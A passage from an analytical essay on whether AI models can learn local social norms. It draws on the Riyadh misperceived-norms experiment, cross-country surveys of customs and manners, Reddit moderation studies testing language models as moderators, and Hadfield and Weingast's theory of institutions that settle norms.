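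One of her own examples supports this reply. At the Balinese cockfights Geertz studied, men bet large sums at even odds on a visibly weaker bird. They did this partly to show loyalty and protect their reputations, so the bets look irrational only if winning money was their sole aim. Geertz's essay on the cockfight describes definite rules for the betting, including that a man almost never bets against a bird owned by his own kin group. A model trained only on the bets might miss this rule, but one with a better description of Balinese life could learn it. The example shows that behaviour alone is poor evidence of a norm, which fits the limitation view.

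Schmer-Galunder also worries that AI systems could damage the practices that give values their meaning. She compares these systems to eighteenth-century German forestry. Foresters planted timber trees at regular intervals and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production rose at first, but the soil deteriorated and the forests became more vulnerable to disease and storms. A widely used model could have a similar effect if people began to expect one another to follow its advice. That would make a community's norms less stable, though not necessarily less determinate. The analogy doesn't show that models have already changed any community's norms.

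AlKhamissi and colleagues make the criticism that bears most directly on existing evidence. They find that six of the 20 cultural tests they examined assume consensus by treating the majority's judgement as the correct answer. One of these, Social Chemistry 101, collects explanations that show varied reasoning, but models still learn from the most common answers. In *The Culture Funnel*, a small model gained 8 points on another of the six, NormAd, after training with cultural tags. The gain shows that the model learned to match the test's answers better, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned norms that whole communities accept, because a majority answer can hide a large minority.

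AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend that tests record disagreement and allow more than one correct answer. This would make culture harder to encode, but it assumes that researchers can describe the disagreement. Dorsey similarly printed both accounts of the naming feast. A model that had learned both accounts could describe the dispute accurately, but a Deer-head man wondering whether to attend would still need to know what that family expected.

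## Private approval, perceived approval and how fast norms change

A family's expectations can be hard to learn because people often keep their opinions about a rule to themselves. They may then all follow a rule that most of them dislike, as in Bicchieri's example of the veil. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A model told to follow the local norm could match what people approve of, what they think others approve of, or what they do.

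### Women's work in Riyadh

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, measured all three in Saudi Arabia. In October 2017 they recruited 500 married men in Riyadh, aged 18 to 35, with at least some college education. The men came to a hotel in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city, and the average man knew 15 of the other 29. The men answered anonymously on their phones whether they agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then guessed how many others in his group had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card.

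Of the 500 men, 87% agreed, but the average guess was only 63%. Nearly three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

The men might have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, so Bursztyn and colleagues checked this in a national online survey of about 1,500 married men. Half were asked directly about the statement, and 82% of them agreed with it. They also reported how many of three other statements they agreed with. The other half saw all four statements together and reported only how many they agreed with, which hid each man's opinion. The difference between the two groups' average counts implied that 80% supported women's work.

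In Riyadh, a randomly chosen half of the men saw a chart of the true share in their own group. All the men then chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers reached 381 of the men by phone.

| Outcome | Men not told the true share | Men told the true share |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
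| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had since interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Average guess of the share of neighbours who approve | 43.9% | 56.6% |

All the differences except the one in employment were statistically significant. The interview figures are based on few cases, about 2 wives in one group and 11 in the other. The husbands reported all the later outcomes themselves.

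If the men were responding to a corrected belief, the chart should have raised sign-ups most among those who had guessed too low. Sign-ups rose from 21.4% to 33.5% among men who had guessed correctly or too low, and hardly changed among those who had guessed too high (30.9% to 28.2%). This fits the explanation, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

The information also affected women's own choices. A survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Only 18% chose the malls, but the share was 15 points higher among women who had learned that 82% of young married men supported women's work.

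Men may guess wrong partly because they rarely discuss the subject with each other. In a later survey of 703 married men, 59% said that their male friends and relatives rarely or very rarely discussed whether women should be allowed to work. On average, men underestimated support by 40 percentage points if their circles discussed it very rarely, and by 4 points if their circles discussed it very often. The wrong guesses could also cause the silence, since a man who expects disapproval has a reason to avoid the subject.

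People don't misjudge every related opinion in the same way. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of male and female students at a university in Riyadh. The students also underestimated support for women working, but the pattern was markedly different for questions about how this affects the family.

### Which fact should a model match?

Suppose a man in Riyadh in 2017 asks a model whether it is acceptable for his wife to work in a shop. If the model matches private approval, it will answer yes, because 87% of men like him approve. If it matches behaviour, it will answer that this is very unusual, because only about 8% of the men's wives worked outside the home. If it matches perceived approval, it will warn him that many men expect their neighbours to object.

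Bicchieri defines a social norm by what people believe others do and approve of, not by what they privately approve of themselves. Bursztyn and colleagues call the norm misperceived, but on Bicchieri's account the men had mistaken beliefs about one another's opinions, and any norm that rested on those beliefs was real for as long as they held them.

The study doesn't fully match her definition, though. The average man guessed that 63% of his group approved, a majority. He may still have worried about the other 37%, or about the rest of the neighbourhood, where men who hadn't seen the chart put support at only 44%. The question was also about whether women should be allowed to work, and a man could agree with that and still think less of a neighbour whose wife worked in a shop. The study shows that men underestimated support, but it doesn't directly measure what they expected others to demand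 of them.

The norm is still determinate, because researchers can measure private approval, perceived approval and behaviour, and a model could in principle learn all three. But the developer still has to choose between them, and the right choice depends on the question. A man who wants to know what his neighbours really think needs to hear about private approval, while a visitor trying to understand why so few women work in shops also needs to hear about perceived approval.

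Tests based on the World Values Survey, which mostly asks for people's own opinions, implicitly treat private approval as the norm. In this case, they would reward a model for describing Riyadh as more permissive than the men believed it was. A model trained mainly on public writing could instead understate private approval, because men who approve but avoid the subject write little about it. Bursztyn and colleagues did not test language models, so this is a guess.

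### When the answer changes the norm

A norm that rests on a mistaken belief can disappear when people learn the truth. Suppose 87 of 100 men approve of women having jobs, but each of the 87 would let his wife take one only if he thought at least 75% of the men approved. If they all guess 63%, none of the wives work. If they learn the true figure and believe it, all 87 would let their wives work, although nobody's private opinion has changed.

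People may believe a correction only in part. If w is the share of the gap that it closes, the men's new guess is

63 + w(87 − 63)

This reaches 75 when w is one half. In this example, everybody changes their behaviour if a correction closes 50% of the gap, but nobody does if it closes only 40%. In reality, men have different thresholds, so the response should be more gradual, such as the rise in sign-ups from 23.5% to 32.0%.

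The actual correction moved beliefs only part of the way, so it weakened the norm without ending it. At the follow-up, men who had seen the chart guessed that 56.6% of their neighbours approved, while the other men guessed 43.9%. If the true share in the wider neighbourhood was also 87%, the chart had closed about 30% of the gap. The true share may have been lower, since the neighbourhood included older and less educated people. Men who had seen the chart may also have told others about it, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

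A model that accurately reported men's opinions would be making the same correction the researchers made. If enough men in Riyadh asked it, perceived approval would rise, and the norm the model was supposed to follow would weaken. A model that told them 63% approve would leave the norm unchanged, but it would be repeating a false belief. The researchers corrected a few hundred men in person, and it is unknown whether a chatbot's answer would be as convincing.

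Private approval was also more stable than perceived approval. In the 2010–2011 Arab Barometer, a survey of public opinion in Arab countries, 79% of Saudi men aged 18 to 35 said a married woman could work outside the home if she wished. The figure in the 2018 national survey was 82%, though the question was slightly different and the figure covers only married men. Private approval therefore seems to have changed little in seven years, whereas one chart shifted perceived approval enough for researchers to detect the change months later.

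A developer who wants a lasting target therefore has a reason to choose approval, even though it isn't the norm in Bicchieri's sense. In a good answer, the model could tell the man that most men his age approve, that many of them don't realise this, and that few wives work outside the home so far.

### What people would do and what they think is appropriate

The Saudi study covered one issue in one country. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) compared personal choices with perceived norms more widely. They asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about 63 everyday scenarios. Each was set in a named country and involved a conflict between a local custom and someone's preference. For example, a guest in Brazil could accept a host's coffee or decline it to avoid caffeine late in the day.

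For each scenario, participants said what they would do themselves and what they thought most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The researchers report 4,098 valid judgements, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that each person judged seven scenarios, since that would give only 2,800.

The table shows how often participants chose the personal preference over the custom.

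| Participants' country | Would do it themselves | Thought it appropriate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% | +12.1 |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% | +2.1 |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% | −3.9 |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% | −7.2 |

Brazilians were more willing to depart from a custom than they thought was appropriate. South Africans more often kept to a custom even though they thought departing from it would be acceptable. Borah and colleagues suggest that people who do this may be choosing the polite action without thinking that anyone requires it. A developer therefore can't infer what people think is appropriate from what they would do by applying the same adjustment everywhere.

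These differences are modest, and they describe the participants better than the norms in their countries, since everyone also judged scenarios set abroad. They also can't show whether people misjudged one another, as the Saudi men did. Testing that would require asking participants what they personally approve of, which can differ from what they would do.

### Why outsiders agree more

For each scenario, Borah and colleagues measured agreement as the share of people who chose the more common answer. Agreement was about 80% when people judged scenarios set in their own country, 89% to 91% for nearby countries and 88% to 89% for distant ones.

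One explanation is that insiders really disagree about their own customs, because they know the exceptions and have seen people break the rules without consequences. Another is that outsiders have a simplified picture of foreign countries. Psychologists have long found that people see more variety in their own group than in others.

The study's instructions suggest that the second explanation accounts for at least some of the gap. The study told participants which choice followed the local custom, so someone who knew nothing about Afghanistan could agree with other outsiders just by deferring to the label. Participants did defer more when the setting was foreign, saying they would follow the custom themselves in 79% of the scenarios set in distant countries, compared with 66% of those set in their own.

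Some of the customs may also have looked wrong to the people they were supposed to describe. According to one scenario, the custom in a Brazilian queue is to put social connections ahead of people's order in line. In the groups the researchers describe, at most 20% of Brazilians would have done so, although 60% to 80% thought that most people would find it appropriate. These Brazilians largely agreed about what the norm was, even though most of them wouldn't have followed it.

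The scenarios might also explain part of the difference, if those set in the participants' own countries happened to involve more debatable customs. Researchers could separate the explanations by having insiders and outsiders judge the same scenarios without a label for the custom.

Agreement of 80% is also weaker evidence of consensus if the groups were small. Many of the published percentages are multiples of 20, which suggests groups of about five. Even when a population is evenly split, the larger side of a random group of five averages 69% of the group. Insiders were therefore more divided than the 80% figure suggests, though they usually leaned one way.

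This gives the obstacle view some support, because even a model that always gave the insiders' most common answer would contradict about one insider in five. But the result also gives both sides reason to be cautious about evidence from outsiders, because their agreement is weak evidence of whether a custom is settled among the people who live with it.

### Whether models know which customs are contested

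A model could at least recognise which customs divide a community. Borah and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 mini and five small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They told each model to answer as people of different countries, ages and genders, and checked whether its answers varied more on the scenarios that divided the participants.

The correlation between a model's agreement with itself and people's agreement with one another was highest for GPT-5.4 mini, at only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. The models' agreement with themselves therefore gave little indication of which customs people disagreed about.

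This looks like a limitation of the models, because some scenarios did divide people more than others, but its size is uncertain. Agreement among about five people is a noisy measure, so even a perfect model would have fallen well short of a correlation of 1. A model might also be able to predict that people disagree about a custom and still give the same answer in every role. It would be a better test to ask models directly, preferably stronger ones, what share of people would follow the custom.

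The models also treated customs as stricter than people did. Without an assigned role, they judged the personal preference appropriate 15% of the time, compared with an average of 28% across the five groups of participants. When asked what they would do themselves, they chose the preference 33% of the time, close to the participants' 29%. So the models erred mainly about the norm. Their answers showed a wide gap between what they would do and what others would accept, while people's answers to the two questions were nearly the same on average.

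### How much manners change in twenty years

Even if a model learns a norm correctly, the norm may change while people are still using the model. The 90-society survey of manners gives some evidence of how quickly norms change, because it repeated questions from a 2000–2003 study. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compares the two sets of ratings for 12 behaviours in ten situations, mainly in 22 societies.

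The changes were small but consistent across societies. The average rating of crying rose by 0.56 points on a five-point scale, and it rose in all 22 societies. Listening to music on headphones became more acceptable in 21 of them, by 0.48 points on average. Flirting became less acceptable by 0.34 points and arguing by 0.31 points.

Even the ratings for crying changed by only about 0.025 points a year. If the change was steady, a model that relied on three-year-old ratings would be off by less than a tenth of a point because of their age. For most of these behaviours the error would be smaller.

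The survey covers only two points in time, so it can't show whether the changes were steady. A norm could have shifted suddenly in 2020, or changed and then changed back. The comparison also leaves out mobile phones, which the researchers added to the newer survey. Norms about a new technology have probably changed more than norms about reading the newspaper.

The direction of change can be hard to predict. The researchers expected vulgar behaviour to become more acceptable because they thought societies were putting less weight on purity, but it became less acceptable. A developer who had used that theory to update an old model would have made its answers worse.

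Opinions on contested moral questions have changed faster than manners. In the World Values Survey, Canadians' average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 between about 2000 and 2020, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rating of crying moved by only about a ninth of its scale in a similar period. In Hong Kong, the rating of homosexuality rose from 0.29 to 0.44, so the two places moved in the same direction but ended up further apart.

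Countries' average answers to the World Values Survey also drifted apart between 1981 and 2022, across the 76 countries that took part, most of all on questions about tolerance and obedience. For example, the share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. The drift slowed in the later rounds of the survey, and countries in the same region became more alike.

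Old data can therefore get both the ranking of countries and their individual levels wrong. A developer can't fix this by making every answer a little more permissive each year, because that would make answers about obedience in Pakistan less accurate. These figures measure people's own opinions, though, and the Saudi results show that beliefs about others' opinions don't always change with them.

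### Updating a target and losing it

Companies release new versions of their leading models several times a year, much faster than manners or moral opinions usually change, so retraining is rarely the slow step in keeping up with them. Researchers collect evidence about norms far less often. The World Values Survey has completed seven rounds in about forty years, and the comparison of everyday manners uses two surveys taken two decades apart.

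Text is more up to date, but old text remains after a norm changes. Suppose a model learns about a custom from 20 years of writing, spread evenly over time, and the custom changed three years ago. Then 15% of the text describes the new custom. A model that ignores dates and follows the majority of its sources would keep giving the old answer until the change was ten years old, however often the company retrained it. A model that gives recent sources more weight, or searches for them when someone asks, could give the new answer much sooner. This kind of failure supports the limitation view.

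The error due to change is roughly the speed of the change multiplied by the age of the evidence. If this error is small, as it is for most of the manners in the survey, the developer only needs to update the model from time to time. Even an abrupt change can be easy to handle if it leaves a clear record. Around the time of the Riyadh experiment, Saudi Arabia announced that it would lift its ban on women driving, and a model with access to the news could have learned of this the same day.

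Learning how neighbours would react to a woman driving would have taken longer, and for a while there may have been no settled expectation to learn. At the follow-up in early 2018, 65% of the men who hadn't seen the chart said they would sign their wives up for driving lessons if they had the chance. That indicates their own willingness, but not what they expected of one another. In such a period, a better model can report that expectations are changing, but it can't give a verdict the community hasn't reached.

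A target can also remain usable when the model's own answers change it. In the earlier example, suppose the model repeatedly reports the true share, 87%, and each report closes half of the remaining gap. Perceived approval then rises from 63% to 75%, 81% and 84%, and continues towards 87%. The target moves at first but settles as people learn the true share, so a developer who keeps measuring it will eventually catch up.

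A norm would never settle if the community changed it whenever outsiders learned it. For example, teenagers might use a greeting to recognise one another and drop it as soon as chatbots start using it. Each update that taught a model the current greeting would lead them to drop it, making the model wrong again. More data would not solve this, even though the teenagers might agree completely at any given moment about which greeting to use.

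## Online communities with written rules and moderators

A model can only guess which greeting a group of teenagers is using this week, because nobody announces it. An online forum's norms are usually clearer, because moderators remove comments that break them and many also publish a list of rules. If models adapt only shallowly because norms are unsettled, they should do comparatively well on forums like these.

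The evidence comes mostly from Reddit, a site with more than a million forums on different subjects. Anyone can start a forum, and volunteer moderators run it within limits the company sets for the whole site.

### What moderators remove

Written rules are an incomplete guide to what moderators enforce, and about half of Reddit's forums had none in 2018. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) therefore inferred forums' norms from the comments moderators removed. They collected 2.8 million comments removed from 100 large forums between May 2016 and March 2017. For each forum, they trained a simple classifier to tell its removed comments from an equal number that had stayed up. They then ran every classifier on all 2.8 million comments to estimate which ones each forum would have removed.

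Finally, three people read samples of comments that either many classifiers or only one would have removed, and tried to name the norm that the comments broke.

| Where moderators enforced the norm | Norms found | Examples of what they removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all 100 forums | 8 | Racist abuse, personal attacks, attacks on moderators |
| A group of forums | 21 | Comments that only express thanks |
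| A single forum | 15 | High-school theories on a science forum |

Many of these norms were unwritten. Moderators of r/AskReddit, for example, removed comments that cited Wikipedia to support an argument, although the forum had no rule against it.

The classifiers had an average F1 score of 71%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Moderators' decisions therefore followed patterns that even a simple program could partly learn. The list of norms is less certain, because the three readers could not identify any norm in 32 of the 100 groups of comments they examined. Some of the norms they named, such as one against excessive hedging, may only reflect the classifiers' mistakes. The method also misses any norm that nobody breaks, because no comments are removed for breaking it.

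Forums seem fairly stable in what they reward. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) compared the comments that members of 80 forums voted for in 2016 and 2022. Most forums rewarded similar qualities in both years, and nearly all rewarded humour. These are broad qualities, so a forum's detailed rules could still have changed.

### What members and moderators value

Moderators' decisions don't show whether members agree with them. Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022), in *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?*, surveyed 2,769 Reddit users about the forums they belonged to. Participants ranked nine values, including quality of content, safety from harassment, and democracy, which meant members' input into moderators' decisions.

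Members of the same forum disagreed a lot about how to rank the values. On average, members ranked a value about 1.8 places from their forum's average rank for it. Random rankings would have given a figure of about 2.2, because a random rank from 1 to 9 is on average 20/9 places from the middle.

Moderators also differed from other members, most notably about democracy. On a scale from −1 (the forum should focus on it less) to 1 (it should focus on it more), moderators averaged 0.15 and other members 0.35. On average, then, both groups wanted more democracy, and moderators wanted it less strongly, although Weld and colleagues describe the difference as moderators wanting their communities to be 56.7% less democratic.

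Disagreement among members about their community's priorities gives only limited support to the view that models adapt shallowly because communities lack settled norms. Two members can disagree about whether quality matters more than safety and still both know that a moderator will remove a racial slur.

### Language models as moderators

A better test is whether moderators agree about particular comments, and whether a model can predict their decisions. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied both questions using five years of public moderation logs from 24 forums, most of them political or controversial. The logs contain 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content. The study counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, made opposite decisions about it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of the decisions.

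In many of these disputes, a moderator was correcting crude software. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its filter for a banned topic searched for the letters "tren". Alipour and colleagues report that bots took part in 46% of disputed cases, but also that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a person. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that disputes among people alone made up about 7% of all decisions, and the second implies about 1%. Both estimates could understate how often moderators would disagree, because a comment that only one moderator looked at counts as undisputed.

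The researchers then gave six language models a forum's name, description and rules, along with a comment, and asked whether to approve or remove it. They used 1,000 cases from each forum, half disputed, with equal numbers of approvals and removals. They treated the last decision in a disputed case as correct. The best model was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, which is well behind current models. Its macro-F1 score is the average of its performance on approvals and on removals, and tossing a coin would score about 0.5.

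| Type of case | Llama 70B's score |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, people only | 0.61 |
| Disputed, with a bot involved | 0.59 |
| Disputed, people only | about 0.51 |
| Undisputed, with a bot involved | about 0.51 |

The model did no better than chance when human moderators had disagreed, as expected if the lack of settled norms is the obstacle. But it also did poorly on undisputed human decisions, where its score was 0.39 short of perfect, and recorded disagreement can't explain that shortfall.

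Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputed cases are intrinsically harder and that better models may not be enough. Their main evidence is a measure of how much a comment's text helps a program predict the moderators' decision:

information = log₂ p(decision, given the comment) − log₂ p(decision, without the comment)

Suppose approvals and removals are equally common. If the program gives the correct decision a probability of 80% after reading the comment, the comment provides 0.68 bits of information. If it gives the correct decision only 30%, the comment was misleading and the result is −0.74 bits. Disputes between people scored lower on this measure than undisputed human decisions.

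But the measure depends on which program makes the prediction, so it can't show that a case would be hard for every model. Undisputed decisions involving bots also scored low, so a low score doesn't require disagreement. Sometimes the text doesn't contain the reason for the decision. Almost 40% of the comments were in the logs because moderators were reviewing the whole conversation. If such comments were in the test, no model could have predicted the decisions about them from the text alone.

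More information about the conversation helps a little. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to decide whether a comment broke a forum's rules and, if so, which one, scored 55.0 out of 100 with the comment alone and 57.7 with the most helpful context. Examples of earlier decisions helped another model, Jev, more, raising its score by 12.35 points in six large forums.

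Written rules can be less useful than these precedents. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) tested ChatGPT on 97 forums and found that it did no better with a forum's official rules than with only the forum's name. A model that fails after reading the rules may therefore lack information about how moderators apply them, a limitation that better data could remove.

To know how much of the error better models could remove, researchers would need several moderators to judge the same comments independently. Moderation logs don't provide this, but a study of the social network Bluesky comes closer. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compared models with Bluesky's moderation service on whether posts were rude. The models agreed with the service 84% to 91% of the time, while the service and two of the researchers agreed with one another 83% to 92% of the time. On this question,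 the models already matched the level of human agreement. But the norm against rudeness applies to the whole platform, and models may do worse on rules specific to a single forum.

### How an institution settles a norm

Members of a moderated forum can disagree about a comment and still know what will happen to it. Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, offer a theory of how this works. They use a mathematical model of one seller and two buyers to explain how a group can punish wrongdoing without police or any other central enforcer.

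The seller sometimes cuts costs in ways a buyer may consider cheating. A boycott deters the seller only if both buyers join, and each loses something by joining. The buyers have different standards, and neither can tell how the other will judge a delivery.

Suppose two buyers each privately condemn half of all borderline deliveries, independently of each other. Both will condemn a quarter of the deliveries, but in half of the cases only one buyer will object, and a lone boycott achieves nothing. Now suppose a merchants' guild announces which deliveries are unacceptable, and both buyers boycott the seller whenever the guild condemns a delivery. The buyers then always act together, even though each privately disagrees with some of the rulings.

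A buyer joins the boycotts only if the guild's standards match their own often enough to make boycotting worthwhile. Each buyer also has a reason not to skip a boycott, because the other buyer would conclude that the arrangement had broken down, and the seller could then cheat both.

The guild in this example is a classification institution, meaning whatever determines which acts are punishable in a group. Hadfield and Weingast argue that such an institution works best if its reasoning is public, stable and general enough for people to predict its rulings. It also has to give one answer in each case and let people argue their side.

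In Bicchieri's terms, the guild changes what the buyers expect of each other. They can disagree about late deliveries as long as each expects the other to act on the guild's ruling. An institution can therefore settle a norm even when opinion is divided. People who hold the obstacle view often infer from divided opinion that there is no norm, which is a mistake when members act on an institution's rulings.

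### Consulting institutions

In their 2026 essay, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell apply this theory to AI. They argue that members of small groups can often settle which acts deserve punishment just by talking to each other. As groups grow, their members become more varied and disagree more often, which creates demand for a body to resolve the disagreements. Such a body can also change a norm deliberately without confusing the group, as when a legislature makes seat belts compulsory.

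On this account, norms are real, but they change, and no list can cover every case. Hadfield and her co-authors conclude that developers can't rely on training alone to put a community's norms into a model. The model also has to read the norms in context by predicting how the community's institutions would classify an act and how likely people are to punish it, and then adjust what it does.

The essay gives the example of an AI system that chooses suppliers for a retailer. A supplier's salesperson sends it emails that insult a racial group or a political party. One community might want the system to drop the supplier, while another might consider the salesperson's opinions irrelevant to business. The essay proposes settling such questions through new institutions, in which citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write standards and judge examples. Developers could train models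 on these judgements, and a model could request a ruling when a case was unclear.

The essay also calls a model competent to within ε if, across the communities it might have to work in, it does at most ε worse than a model that already knows their norms. The margin allows for losses while the model learns those norms. If a community has ten rules, and a model can learn each one only by breaking it once and losing a point, even a perfect learner will finish ten points behind.

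Disagreement among moderators limits how well training can teach a model to predict their rulings, but the model can still follow a ruling if it asks for one first. Suppose six of a forum's ten moderators would remove a certain joke, four would leave it up, and whoever is on duty decides. Even a model that knows all ten opinions can do no better than predict removal, which is right 60% of the time. If the model shows the joke to the moderator on duty before posting it, it will know the answer.

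But moderators are unpaid and can't answer constant questions, so a model should ask only when a case is really in doubt. Borah and colleagues' results suggest that models are poor at recognising such cases, although the models they tested were small. Even strong models misread sanctions in the experiments with invented norms, so they may not yet be able to learn a community's norms by watching how people react.

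Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, similarly define a norm as behaviour that a community encourages through an established pattern of approval and disapproval. They doubt that the members of a society share a deep common goal that an AI system could learn, and think societies hold together because they have ways of resolving conflicts. They compare a chatbot to a forum moderator, except that the chatbot moderates its own output.

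Leibo and colleagues put more emphasis on norms that nobody can state precisely, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People recognise violations of these norms, but a written standard would do little to help a model. Leibo and colleagues are also more impressed by what models learn in training. A model told to act like a human janitor already distinguishes a stray candy wrapper, which is probably rubbish, from a stray phone, which probably isn't.

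These positions are compatible if models learn widely shared norms in training and institutions settle local or disputed ones. A model doesn't need guidance from a forum's moderators to treat racist abuse as unacceptable, but it might need their guidance on whether thanking someone counts as clutter.

### When there is nobody to ask

Many communities have no institution that rules on the question a user wants answered. Nigerian courts, for example, don't decide whether a guest in Kano may refuse a second helping.

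Hadfield and her co-authors can reply that a classification institution can be informal. It can consist of what people criticise, mock or let pass, and a model could learn from these reactions if they agree. If half the hosts take offence when a guest refuses and the other half when a guest accepts, a model that observes more dinners will learn only that the hosts disagree.

A community could create a formal body to settle its norms, as a trade association might for its members' AI systems. But a committee on table manners wouldn't settle anything until hosts and guests followed its rulings. Formal bodies therefore work best in groups that already accept an authority, such as forums, workplaces and some religious communities, and are much less useful for everyday manners.

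If, as the theory holds, people create institutions when ambiguity starts causing problems, some of the remaining gaps may be minor because members mostly agree or their disagreements do little harm. But a community may also lack an institution because it is too divided to agree on who should decide, and then the unanswered questions may be among the most important.

### When members reject a ruling

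An institution's ruling may differ from what the community's members accept. This is especially a problem on Reddit, because moderators can delete a comment without anyone's help. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, by contrast, a ruling has no effect unless ordinary members act on it.

Removals alone show what moderators enforce, which may differ from what members expect of one another. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found eight norms across nearly all forums, one of which was against abusing and criticising moderators. Members may well condemn the abuse but not the criticism. Alipour and colleagues also found that complaints about moderators' decisions were one of the main themes in disputed comments.

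One reply, based on Hadfield and Weingast's theory, is that a ruling establishes a norm only to the extent that people coordinate their behaviour around it. In the earlier example of the uncle in debt, the elders' ruling that he owes half the school fees has not become the norm if the neighbours keep shaming uncles who pay only half.

This reply saves the theory, but the model then needs information about both what the institution has ruled and whether people act on the ruling. On a forum, researchers could compare what moderators remove with what members report or vote down. If members regularly upvote the kind of comment that moderators remove, the ruling has little support among them.

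As with the question about women's work in Riyadh, whose judgment a model should go by depends on what the user wants to know. The moderators' judgment matters if the user wants to know whether a comment will stay up, and the regulars' judgment matters if the user wants to know whether they will like the person who wrote it.

### When the rules run out

No set of rules settles every case in advance. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the open texture of rules. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly applies to cars, but it may be unclear whether bicycles or roller skates count as vehicles. Hart thought that judges have a choice to make in such cases.

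The pattern is similar in the Reddit logs. Rules about format, such as a minimum length for comments, rarely led to disputes, because anyone can check whether a comment is long enough. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones, probably because whether a comment counts as trolling depends on what the commenter intended. Some rules are open to interpretation almost by design. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), a study of how rules spread across Reddit, quotes one forum's first rule as "don't be a dick".

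An institution can deal with open texture by ruling on new cases as they arise. Each ruling settles one case and helps people predict similar ones. Jev improved with earlier decisions, which suggests that models can use precedents this way too.

Precedents help less if moderators contradict one another and nobody has the final word. Hadfield and Weingast point out that legal systems usually have a single supreme court for this reason. Reddit's forums have a weaker arrangement. The last decision stands, perhaps only because no other moderator looked at the comment again. When one human moderator reversed another, the one who made the reversal had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues see this as experts correcting less experienced moderators, but 51 days is a small difference when some moderators have served for years.

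Until moderators rule on a new kind of case, there may be no fact about what the forum requires, and the obstacle view is right about that period. A model can still tell the user that the case is new, estimate how the moderators will decide, and suggest asking them. On Reddit the wait for a ruling is usually short, because moderators remove most offending comments within a day. In a community whose elders meet once a year, a guest might have to act long before anyone could say what the rule was.
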